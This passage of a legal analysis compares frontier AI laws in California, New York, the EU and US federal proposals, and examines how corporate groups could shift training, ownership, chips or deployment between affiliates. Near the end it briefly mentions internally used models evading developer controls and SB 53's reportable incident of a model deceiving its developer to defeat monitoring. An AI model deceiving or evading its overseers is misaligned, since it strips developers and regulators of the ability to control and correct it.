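The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), repealed all of this and adopted California's definitions of affiliate, frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the new revenue test as a narrowing of the law. For some companies it is the opposite:

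- A laboratory has spent $300 million of its investors' money on training frontier models and earns $20 million a year. It was a large developer under the original test and is an ordinary frontier developer under the new one.
- A software group with revenues of $30 billion trains one model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of $80 million. The original Act did not cover the model at all, while the amended one makes the group's developer a large frontier developer.

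The duties are also close to California's, though New York has no matching protection for employees who report dangers. A frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than California's 15 days. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original maximums.

Unlike California, New York requires large frontier developers to disclose their ownership. Under the companion bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 9449*, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded group,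 the threshold is 50 per cent.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes, so the office will learn of many transfers. But the clause that moved the duties to the buyer has been removed, and the amended definition still applies to the company that trained the model. The New York State Senate bill allows a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file, which is a small amount for a company with revenues above $500 million.

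Like the original, the amended Act also defines a person to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53 has no such definition. A New York court might use the Act's definition to treat affiliates that trained a model together as a single developer, although nothing in the Act requires it to.

Hochul and the lawmakers had a narrower understanding about models that somebody else has modified. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces a passage about it from her signing memorandum. The passage would let a developer that reports an incident with a model modified by an "unaffiliated third party" explain how little it knows about the incident. The word "unaffiliated" implies that a developer could not plead ignorance of what its sister company had done. The reporting section of the amended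 Act does not include the passage, so the passage is at most a guide to what the governor meant.

### Providers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates *providers* of general-purpose AI models. A provider develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity.

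A company can be a provider under this definition without training the model itself. If a French company pays an American laboratory to build a model and then sells it in Europe under its own brand, the French company is the provider. Training alone does not meet the definition, so if the American laboratory trains another model and never supplies it to anyone in Europe, the EU's rules for providers do not normally apply to the laboratory, however large the model is. California's law would cover the laboratory as soon as it started a training run of more than 10^26 operations.

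A company also places a model on the market if it builds the model into its own product, such as a chatbot, and offers that product in Europe. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, make an exception for models used only in internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

All providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

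The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to carry systemic risk in Europe but is not a frontier model in California. The provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a smaller model into the category because of its abilities or reach, and can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. This gives it more freedom than the Californian department has, or than the Attorney General had in the July draft of SB 53.

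Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, an adapter becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For an original that took 6 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 2 × 10^25. If the adapter cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act and do not bind the courts.

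California adds any later training to the training used for the original model. The EU compares the two amounts, so the same amount of later training can meet the EU's test for a small model but not for a large one.

The EU's definition of provider has no revenue test, so it needs no rule for adding up a group's revenue. The definition also does not make one affiliate responsible as provider for a model that another has placed on the market. A small start-up with a sufficiently large model has the same basic duties as a very rich company, though the maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

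Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market by then. The main change for them in 2026 came on 2 August, when the Commission's power under the Act to enforce the rules with fines took effect. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, known as the digital omnibus, were mostly about delaying separate rules for high-risk AI systems. They would not have changed the definition of provider or the 10^25 presumption.

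### The federal bills

US federal proposals have used several tests of company size. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an early draft, the Great American AI Act, defined a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. A laboratory without sales would have had no duties under that draft.

The FRONTIER Act dropped that condition. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. The text of that month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), starts with any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. It then adds two higher tiers, both measured "together with its affiliates"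 over the preceding 36 months:

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, every frontier developer would have to provide transparency and incident reports. Large developers would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. Specialist organisations licensed by the government would also assess the very large ones.

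A developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A laboratory that has earned $200 million over three years and spent $3 billion on developing AI would be a large frontier developer under this bill but not under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act. One that had spent as much but earned nothing would be in the lowest tier. The three-year period makes a company's status steadier, because one poor year does not take it below the threshold.

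The definition of affiliate in the July federal text is flawed because it covers only control "through an intermediary", whether one entity controls the other or a third controls both. The state laws cover both direct and indirect control. Read literally, the federal definition excludes a parent that owns a laboratory directly, so the parent's revenue does not count. The parent would become an affiliate if it put a holding company between itself and the laboratory.

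This is probably a drafting mistake. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the tiers as "measured with affiliates" and mentions no exception for direct subsidiaries. A court might well read the definition the same way. Still, a company that wanted to stay in a lower tier could argue that its direct subsidiaries don't count, which it could not argue under either state law.

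The July bill would also have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. As training methods become more efficient, a developer may be able to train an equally capable model with less computing power. Congress would then have to pass another law to cover that developer.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some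 of those laws.

The proposals would apply at different stages. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before either internal or external deployment. A company that kept a powerful model for its own use would therefore avoid the MONITOR Act's check but still face testing under the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

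### Where the company and the model are

None of the AI laws depends on where a company is incorporated, unlike Germany's codetermination laws. New York's Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". That covers a model trained in Texas by a Delaware company once people in New York can use it. The Act exempts universities in the state for academic research.

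SB 53 has no comparable clause. It defines a frontier developer as a person who trained a frontier model, without specifying where. California's courts generally presume that a state law does not apply to conduct entirely outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. A foreign developer with no office, servers or customers in California could therefore probably resist the law's application. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever they are established, and normally requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

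The table compares the three enacted laws with the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which is only a proposal.

| Law | Company bound | Trigger | What counts across the group | Territorial reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force) | The developer that trained the model or began to | More than 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Revenue of all affiliates | Not stated |
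| RAISE Act as amended (New York, from 1 January 2027) | The same | The same | Revenue of all affiliates | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| AI Act (EU, in force) | The provider that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name | Placing a general-purpose model on the market; stricter duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Nothing in the definition of provider | Any provider that places a model on the EU market |
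| FRONTIER Act (US, July 2026 text) | The developer that trained the model or began to | More than 10^26 operations; more duties at two levels of revenue and AI spending | Revenue and AI spending of affiliates, but on a literal reading not of a direct parent or subsidiary | Entities operating in interstate or foreign commerce |

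## Moving a model or a training run to an affiliate

Under California's SB 53, most duties fall on the company that trained a model, and a corporate group can choose which of its companies does the training. The four transfers below are hypothetical. Lawyers have published views on some of the legal questions, but many of the answers given here are based only on the wording of the Acts.

### A subsidiary with no revenue

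A parent company with annual revenue of $2 billion founds a subsidiary and owns all its shares. The subsidiary trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It sells nothing, so it has no revenue of its own.

Based on its own revenue alone, the subsidiary would be an ordinary frontier developer and would avoid most of the Act. The affiliate clause adds the parent's $2 billion in revenue, so the subsidiary is a large frontier developer from the first day of training. New York's amended Act gives the same result.

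But at Mannesmann the rules did not cover the parent company, and SB 53 has the same gap. Only the subsidiary has to publish and report, unless the parent has trained a frontier model itself. A parent that has trained one remains a frontier developer after the move, though probably only for its older models.

Some of the subsidiary's duties become unclear when the parent's staff do the work:

- *Incidents.* The 15 days for reporting an incident start when the developer discovers it. If the parent's security team finds the problem and does not tell the subsidiary, the period has arguably not begun.
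- *Internal use.* The summaries cover risks from "internal use" of the developer's models. If the parent's engineers use the model, that may not be internal use by the subsidiary. It may not be deployment either, which requires a third party.
- *Public statements.* The Act forbids a frontier developer to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its models. In many groups the parent's chief executive does most of the talking, and the parent is not a frontier developer.

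A court could close these gaps by treating the parent's knowledge and conduct as the subsidiary's. The Act's final provisions give some support for this because they require courts to construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Employees could also lose whistleblower protection. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken the law. This rule may not protect a safety team that works for the parent. California's general whistleblower law covers employees of any company, but Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that it protects only reports of legal violations. It would protect an engineer at the parent who revealed that the subsidiary had concealed an incident, but not one who warned that a lawful training run was dangerous.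 Neither law covers contractors, whom AI companies often hire for safety testing.

### When the parent decides on a release

Employees' seats on the board of a Mannesmann steelworks gave them much less influence when the parent company made the large decisions. A safety duty on an AI subsidiary might likewise have little effect if the parent decides which models to train and when to release them.

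The comparison with codetermination is too pessimistic for much of SB 53. Codetermination gave employees a say in decisions, so it weakened when the decisions moved elsewhere. SB 53 mostly requires companies to provide information, such as a summary of risk tests or a report of an incident. The public can use this information no matter who made the decisions, as long as the subsidiary knows the facts.

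The safety framework depends more on who is in charge. It must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Suppose the subsidiary commits in its framework to a month of tests on whether a model can help with biological weapons, and the parent orders a release after a week to keep up with a competitor. The subsidiary's managers can refuse, but the parent can replace them. If they obey, the subsidiary violates the Act and faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.05 per cent of the parent's annual revenue. The parent has no framework of its own to violate. The parent could also tell the subsidiary to change the framework before the release, since the Act requires only that the developer publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

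However, a single company could change its framework just as easily, and the maximum penalty would be the same. Under parity, Mannesmann's shareholders could not decide everything alone, so moving decisions to a parent without parity gave them more power. SB 53 already leaves release decisions to the developer's managers, so an AI group gains less from the separation. But the state may find it harder to collect a penalty from a subsidiary with no revenue and few assets.

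### A 30 per cent stake and a supply contract

An AI company with revenues of $3 billion moves its training into a joint venture. The company holds 30 per cent of the venture's shares and supplies all its computing power under a ten-year contract. The venture trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $50 million a year from it.

If the AI company controls the venture, their combined revenue is $3.05 billion and the venture is a large frontier developer. If nobody with substantial revenue controls it, only its own $50 million counts, so it is an ordinary frontier developer with lighter duties and no civil penalties under the Act. This arrangement goes further than Mannesmann's holding structure, which never reduced the duties of the steelmaking companies.

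SB 53 does not define control. The law firm Steptoe writes that a developer's affiliates may include major investors, but gives no reasons. One argument for this view is that SB 53 defines an affiliate in nearly the same words as Rule 405 under the federal Securities Act of 1933. Rule 405 defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, by contract or otherwise. If a California court adopted that meaning, it would have to examine what the AI company could actually make the venture do.

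The answer would depend partly on who holds the other 70 per cent of the shares. If one investment fund holds them all, it can outvote the AI company every time. If hundreds of small investors hold them and shareholders usually cast only 55 per cent of all votes, the AI company has 30 of those 55 and can normally win alone.

Control also depends on the terms of the supply contract. An ordinary contract for computing power probably does not give the supplier control, even if the venture would struggle to find another supplier. A clause that let the AI company choose which models the venture trained would come much closer to control. A right to veto large training runs is harder to classify, because it lets the AI company stop a project but not order one.

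The venture's lawyers could point to Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated. According to *Influence Without Control* (2026), a law called SB 21 replaced the state's open-ended test of actual control with one based on ownership thresholds and authority over the board. An investor with less than a third of a company can now vote, lobby the managers and have limited representation on the board without taking on a controller's legal duties. The AI company's 30 per cent stake would be just below that threshold.

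Delaware's rule, however, concerns duties owed to a company and its other shareholders, while SB 53 is meant to inform the public about dangerous models. A state could want to protect active investors from lawsuits and still count their revenue for a safety law. A fixed threshold like Delaware's would also make the law easier to avoid. *Influence Without Control* describes control under SB 21 as something companies can design in advance. If California adopted the same threshold, an AI company could stop buying shares at 33 per cent. The present uncertainty makes planning harder for honest companies, but also for those trying to avoid the law.

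Thyssen owned a quarter of the tube company, which gave it similar influence without control. Mannesmann's managers cited possible disagreements with Thyssen when they objected to the union's proposals in 1980.

In New York, the ownership statement would reveal the AI company's stake, but only large frontier developers have to file one. If the venture claims it is not large, the state will not receive the information it needs to check that claim. If the AI company's engineers took part in the training, a court might also treat the two companies as a group acting in concert, and so as one developer.

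The AI company might later buy the finished model from the venture. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the Act passed, criticises revenue thresholds partly because they can favour large buyers that outsource regulated work to smaller, exempt companies.

The EU can often avoid deciding who controls the venture, because an AI company that has the venture develop a model and sells it in Europe under its own name is the provider, however much of the venture it owns. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that when several partners develop a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but sometimes the consortium itself.

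### Training divided between two companies

One company trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. An unrelated company with revenues of $900 million downloads them and trains the model further, using another 0.5 × 10^26. The finished model has taken 1.3 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has used 10^26 itself.

According to Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, SB 53 seems to count the original training towards the computing threshold, because the threshold covers several stages of a model's development. The second company would then be a large frontier developer. *More on SB 53* disagrees because the definition of a frontier developer requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. On that reading, a company that customises someone else's model has no duties. A reader replied under the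 post that the Act expressly includes the original training run in the total.

Each side relies on a different provision. The provision on total computation determines whether a model is a frontier model, and a model trained with 1.3 × 10^26 operations probably is. The provision on how much computation a person has used determines whether a company is a frontier developer, and the second company has used only 0.5 × 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading of the Act, a frontier model can therefore exist without a frontier developer. *More on SB 53* has the better argument from the wording, since Curl does not address the requirement about what the person has used, but Curl's reading fits the Act's purpose better, because otherwise companies could deploy models near the frontier with little oversight.

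*California SB 53*, a compliance guide by two lawyers (Acheson and Epstein, 2025), recommends estimating the cumulative computing power used for every foundation model a company has trained, fine-tuned or modified. This is prudent but often impossible with someone else's model. Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose how much computing power it used to train Qwen, its family of open models.

Counting the original training could also extend the Act to companies far from AI research. *More on SB 53* cites a figure of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million. If a published model's training had already used more than 10^26 operations, any of these companies might become a large frontier developer by fine-tuning the model for customer service. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively. To exclude such companies, Curl suggests counting all the training but limiting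 the Act to companies with a substantial AI development business. That limit would bring back a weakness of the 1951 Act, because a group can change what counts as a company's business by moving activities between affiliates.

Two companies in the same group could also divide the training between them, since SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but not, on its wording, their computing power. The one-third law is a closer German parallel than Mannesmann, because it lets a group stay below the threshold by spreading its staff over several subsidiaries. Dividing a training run has practical limits, though, since a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would need at least five companies. A court might also find that the company directing the project intended to use all the computing power itself, through its affiliates.

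Distillation is a simpler way around the threshold. Suppose one affiliate trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only internally. Another uses that model's output to train a smaller one with 0.3 × 10^26 operations, and sells it. The first affiliate still has to publish a framework and report on internal use, but nobody has to publish a release report for the smaller model, even if it is almost as capable. Curl suggests that California may need to count the larger model's training too, but admits that this would be hard to apply.

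The EU's test is clearer for the two unrelated companies. The second company's training uses 62.5 per cent as much compute as the original, well over the one-third threshold in the Commission's guidelines, so the company becomes the provider of a new model if it places the result on the European market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, it must then meet all the duties for models with systemic risk, including notifying the Commission, because the original model was already above 10^25 operations.

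If the company had added only 0.25 × 10^26 operations, the proportion would have been 31 per cent, so the modification would not have made it a provider. But the total would have been 1.05 × 10^26, enough to make it a frontier developer in California on Curl's reading. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible for a model that another company modifies below the one-third threshold. The exception is a modified model that the other company markets under its own name.

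The one-third test does not apply if the second company is working for the first. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further development on the original provider's behalf counts as part of the same model. A provider therefore cannot pass its duties to a sister company just by hiring it to do the later training. The Commission's guidelines are easier to revise than the Act. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists new guidance on general-purpose models, alongside the digital omnibus, which became applicable on 27 July 2026.

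### Selling a finished model

A company with revenues of $4 billion has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations but has not released it. In February 2027 it sells the model and all rights in it to an unrelated company founded a month earlier.

Selling a model by handing over its weights for the buyer to use, modify and copy counts as deployment, so the seller must publish a release report with summaries of its risk assessments.

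After the sale, the buyer runs the model but has fewer duties than the seller. The buyer, which has trained no models, can sell access to the model without a safety framework, and SB 53 does not require it to protect the weights from theft. The seller remains a frontier developer. Acheson and Epstein write that a company stays subject to the Act for any model that brought it under the Act, though they cite no provision for this and do not discuss sales.

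It is unclear whether the seller must report an accident that happens at the buyer. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models", which could mean the models it trained or the models it owns. If it means the models it owns, nobody has to report. If it means the models it trained, the seller must report within 15 days of discovering the incident, but it may never learn of one. The seller could require the buyer by contract to pass on such information, but the Act does not oblige it to do so.

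The buyer may also modify the model. *More on SB 53* warned that the bill might force the original developer to publish a new report after a third party modified its model, and proposed a sentence to rule this out, but the legislature did not add one. The risk to the seller seems small, because the duty to publish arises from deploying a model, and the seller does not deploy the buyer's version. Whether the Act covers the buyer depends on the dispute about divided training. If Curl is right, even modest fine-tuning could make the buyer a frontier developer, since its total would start at the seller's 3 × 10^26. Otherwise, the buyer could keep modifying the model without coming under the Act, as long as its own training stayed below the threshold.

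The buyer would certainly come under the Act by starting a large training run of its own. Even then, the heavier duties could apply later, because the revenue test uses the preceding calendar year:

| Date | What the buyer does | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Buys the model, then earns $900 million from it by December | Not a frontier developer |
| October 2027 | Starts training a successor with 4 × 10^26 operations | Ordinary frontier developer, because it had no revenue in 2026 |
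| 1 January 2028 | Continues the training run | Large frontier developer, because it earned more than $500 million in 2027 |

A buyer that started training in its first month could have almost a year before the heavier duties applied. SB 53 does not add a business's past revenue to that of the company that buys it. There would be no delay if the buyer had a controlling owner with enough revenue in 2026, so the seller could not gain one by selling to its own subsidiary. The seller would stop being a large frontier developer in January 2028 if its revenue fell below $500 million in 2027.

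Under SB 53, the seller stays bound but the new operator may not be. Mannesmann's lease of its steelworks had the opposite effect, because the 1951 Act bound the tube company that took over the furnaces and let the parent leave its coverage after six years. SB 53's arrangement is worse for incident reports, because the operator is likely to know first when something goes wrong.

New York's original transfer clause, since repealed, would have moved the duties to this buyer. An early print of the bill, New York State Senate's *S. 6953--A*, required the rights the buyer acquired to include the right to resell the model. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the seller must now instead renew its ownership statement, and the responsible office publishes a list of developers that have filed.

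The penalty for failing to file is worded more broadly than the duty to file. It applies to "any person" that develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement, but the Act never defines that term. The state could try to use this wording against the buyer, which would answer that only large frontier developers have to file. The New York State Senate bill also allows a large frontier developer to argue that someone else is responsible for harm. That could help the seller after an accident, but it does not remove any duty to report one.

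According to Orrick, a provider's duties in the EU last throughout the model's life cycle. If the seller has never offered the model in Europe and the buyer launches it there under its own name, the buyer would most naturally count as the provider, even though it did none of the original training. The European regulator could then demand documents and incident reports from the company that runs the model.

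## Moving computing power and deployment to other companies

A developer can also keep its model and sell the chips it runs on, or keep both and let another company deal with the customers. Selling the chips makes no difference under a law that counts computing operations, but it can matter a great deal under a law that regulates the owners of data centres. American export law had a related weakness until November 2026 because it controlled who could receive advanced chips but not who could rent time on them.

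### Who owns the chips

Coverage under SB 53 depends on how much computing power a person "has used, or intends to use" to train a model. If a developer sells its 50,000 chips to an investment fund, rents them back and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer, just as it would have been without the sale. The fund has no duties because it has trained nothing. The EU's thresholds also count operations, regardless of who owns the hardware.

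A law could instead put duties on data centres, for example by requiring the owner of any large site to protect stored model weights against theft or to check who its customers are. Selling the site would then pass the duty to the buyer. If the duty fell on the operator rather than the owner, a lease or management contract might be enough to transfer it.

Sometimes that is the right result, since the company that controls access to a data centre should be responsible for its security. But the operator usually can't see what a developer is training there, so it could do little to fulfil a duty to test models or report their failures. Regulating data centres is still useful because they are hard to hide, and an operator's records could help the state check a developer's own count of its computing operations.

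### The Hyperion joint venture

Companies already set up separate firms to own data centres, and they give financial reasons for doing so. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to develop and own Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana. The funds own 80 per cent and Meta owns 20 per cent, and each side pays its share of the roughly $27 billion in development costs. These costs cover the buildings and the long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections. They do not include chips, so Meta may well own those itself.

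Meta contributed land and unfinished construction work. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Once the campus is complete, Meta will rent all of it on leases with an initial four-year term and options to extend. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may owe a capped payment that depends on the campus's value at that time. Meta also manages the construction and the property.

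Meta said the deal gave it speed and flexibility. Converge Digest's *Meta and Blue Owl Form $27B JV for Hyperion AI Data Center* adds that such structures let a company build faster without tying up its balance sheet. Nothing in the announcement suggests that safety law played a part. Newsom had signed SB 53 three weeks earlier, but the deal doesn't change Meta's obligations under that law, because Meta is the developer of any frontier model it trains at Hyperion.

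A duty on data centre owners, however, would fall on the joint venture. A law that attributed each site to its majority owner would link Hyperion to an investment firm rather than to its only tenant. A duty on operators might bind the venture, Meta as the property manager, or both, depending on how the law defined "operator".

Mannesmann did the reverse, keeping its steelworks and leasing them to a subsidiary. The closest AI equivalent would be a parent company that owns the chips and rents them to a subsidiary for training. SB 53 would then apply to the subsidiary, but it would not apply to the parent just because the parent owns the chips.

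### Renting chips abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a licence requirement from November 2023 also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The companies therefore could not avoid the restrictions simply by buying chips through those subsidiaries.

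According to the legal alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that the export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy a cutting-edge Nvidia processor could therefore still rent time on one. For example, a data centre company in Malaysia could import the chips and rent them to a developer in Beijing, who could train much the same model as if the chips were in China.

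BIS issued a rule against this in November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions. It came four years after the first chip controls, nearly as long as the five years West Germany took to close the gap for holding companies.

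The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for some exports, re-exports and transfers of advanced chips. A supplier needs one if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries.

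"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That limit is low for training, because 760 H100s would need roughly a decade to perform 10^26 operations at typical efficiency.

A developer might try to stay below the limit by renting 700 chips in each of forty data centres. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and work as a unified whole. The forty sites would have to work together in this way to train one large model. Running finished models is easier to divide, because each site can run its own copy without connecting to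 the others. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

The rule also applies if a data centre imports chips for local customers and later starts renting them to a Chinese developer above the limit. The data centre's owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

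### What the export rule leaves out

The rule does not ban these rentals, since BIS decides on licence applications case by case. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which products an online shop displays. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent thousands of chips for recommendations and then use some of them to train a general model. The data centre would need a licence for the new use but might not notice the change.

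The duties fall on exporters and data centres rather than on the Chinese developer, which the US cannot easily punish. BIS expects suppliers to investigate their customers, including whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the listed countries. But the licence requirement for new exports depends on what the supplier knows, and a customer using a front company may deceive even a careful supplier. BIS is relying partly on its power over future supplies, since a data centre that loses access to American chips will struggle to stay competitive.

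Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirement applies even without evidence about the final user. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports.

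BIS may still change the rule, which is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. Companies may also dispute the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". The same rule formally repeals an earlier one, never enforced, that would have controlled the export of some model weights. American export law now applies to chips and some of their remote uses, but no longer has a specific category for model weights.

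### Release by an affiliate or a licensee

A developer can also move deployment to another company, keep the model for itself or leave a market. The table summarizes how SB 53 and the EU's AI Act apply in each case.

| Who uses or offers the model | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases it | Release report, with risk summaries if the developer is large | Provider's duties, whichever way the model reaches customers |
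| A licensee or affiliate releases it | Release report when the developer supplies an outside licensee; unclear for an affiliate | The original developer normally stays responsible for the model |
| Only the developer's own staff use it | No release report; large developers send the state confidential risk summaries | Unclear, except for some internal uses that the Commission counts as placing on the market |
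| The developer withdraws it from the market | The developer remains a frontier developer | No provider's duties for a model that never reached the EU market |

Under California law, licensing a model to an outside company counts as deployment. A developer that gives a bank a copy of the weights to run on the bank's own servers must publish a release report, even if the public never uses the model.

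An affiliate is harder to classify because SB 53 does not specify whether it counts as a third party. Suppose a developer gives its model to a sister company, which sells access to the public. If the sister company is not a third party, the developer could argue that it has not deployed the model. The sister company has not trained a frontier model, so it owes no report either. But a developer probably does make a model available to the public when it gives the model to an affiliate to sell public access. The definition of deployment does not require the developer to deal with customers directly, and courts must interpret the Act liberally.

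The EU's rules leave less room to escape oversight by moving deployment to another company. The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, as listed by Freshfields, include downloads, cloud services, mobile apps and copies on a customer's own infrastructure. If another company builds the model into its product, the original developer remains responsible for the model unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

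That exception gives developers a way to pass on their duties by contract. An American developer could license its model to a software company on the condition that nobody offers it in Europe. If the software company launches a European product anyway, it presumably takes on the duties for the model, though it may know little about how the developer trained it. The developer could sue for breach of contract, but the European regulator would face a company that could not answer most of its questions.

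### Use inside the company

Companies often use a model themselves before they release it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. A company can also keep a model in-house permanently and use it to develop the next one. Such a model could still cause harm, for example by evading its developer's controls.

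SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company sends summaries of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

The public does not see these summaries. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict access to staff who need the information. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists their removal from public disclosure among the changes that narrowed the bill. If a company uses a new model internally for nine months, outsiders can read the company's general framework but may learn nothing about the model. Keeping a model internal permanently can therefore be a way to avoid public scrutiny without moving anything to another company.

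The state also gets limited information. The company has to send the state a summary of "any assessment" it makes, so a company that seldom assesses its internal models has little to send.

Incident reports provide a further check. Most types of reportable incident involve death, injury or very large damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception could easily happen during internal use, and the state's reporting form must include whether an incident happened during such use. However, the developer can report the deception only if it discovers it.

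The EU's AI Act is much less clear. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act applies to internal use, and makes a case from the Act's definitions that it does. One argument concerns AI systems, which are usable products such as chatbots or coding assistants, not the models inside them. The Act covers a provider that puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its Paris staff an internal coding assistant arguably does this. Even if this is right, few duties may follow, because the Act's heavier duties for systems mostly concern high-risk uses such as screening job applicants.

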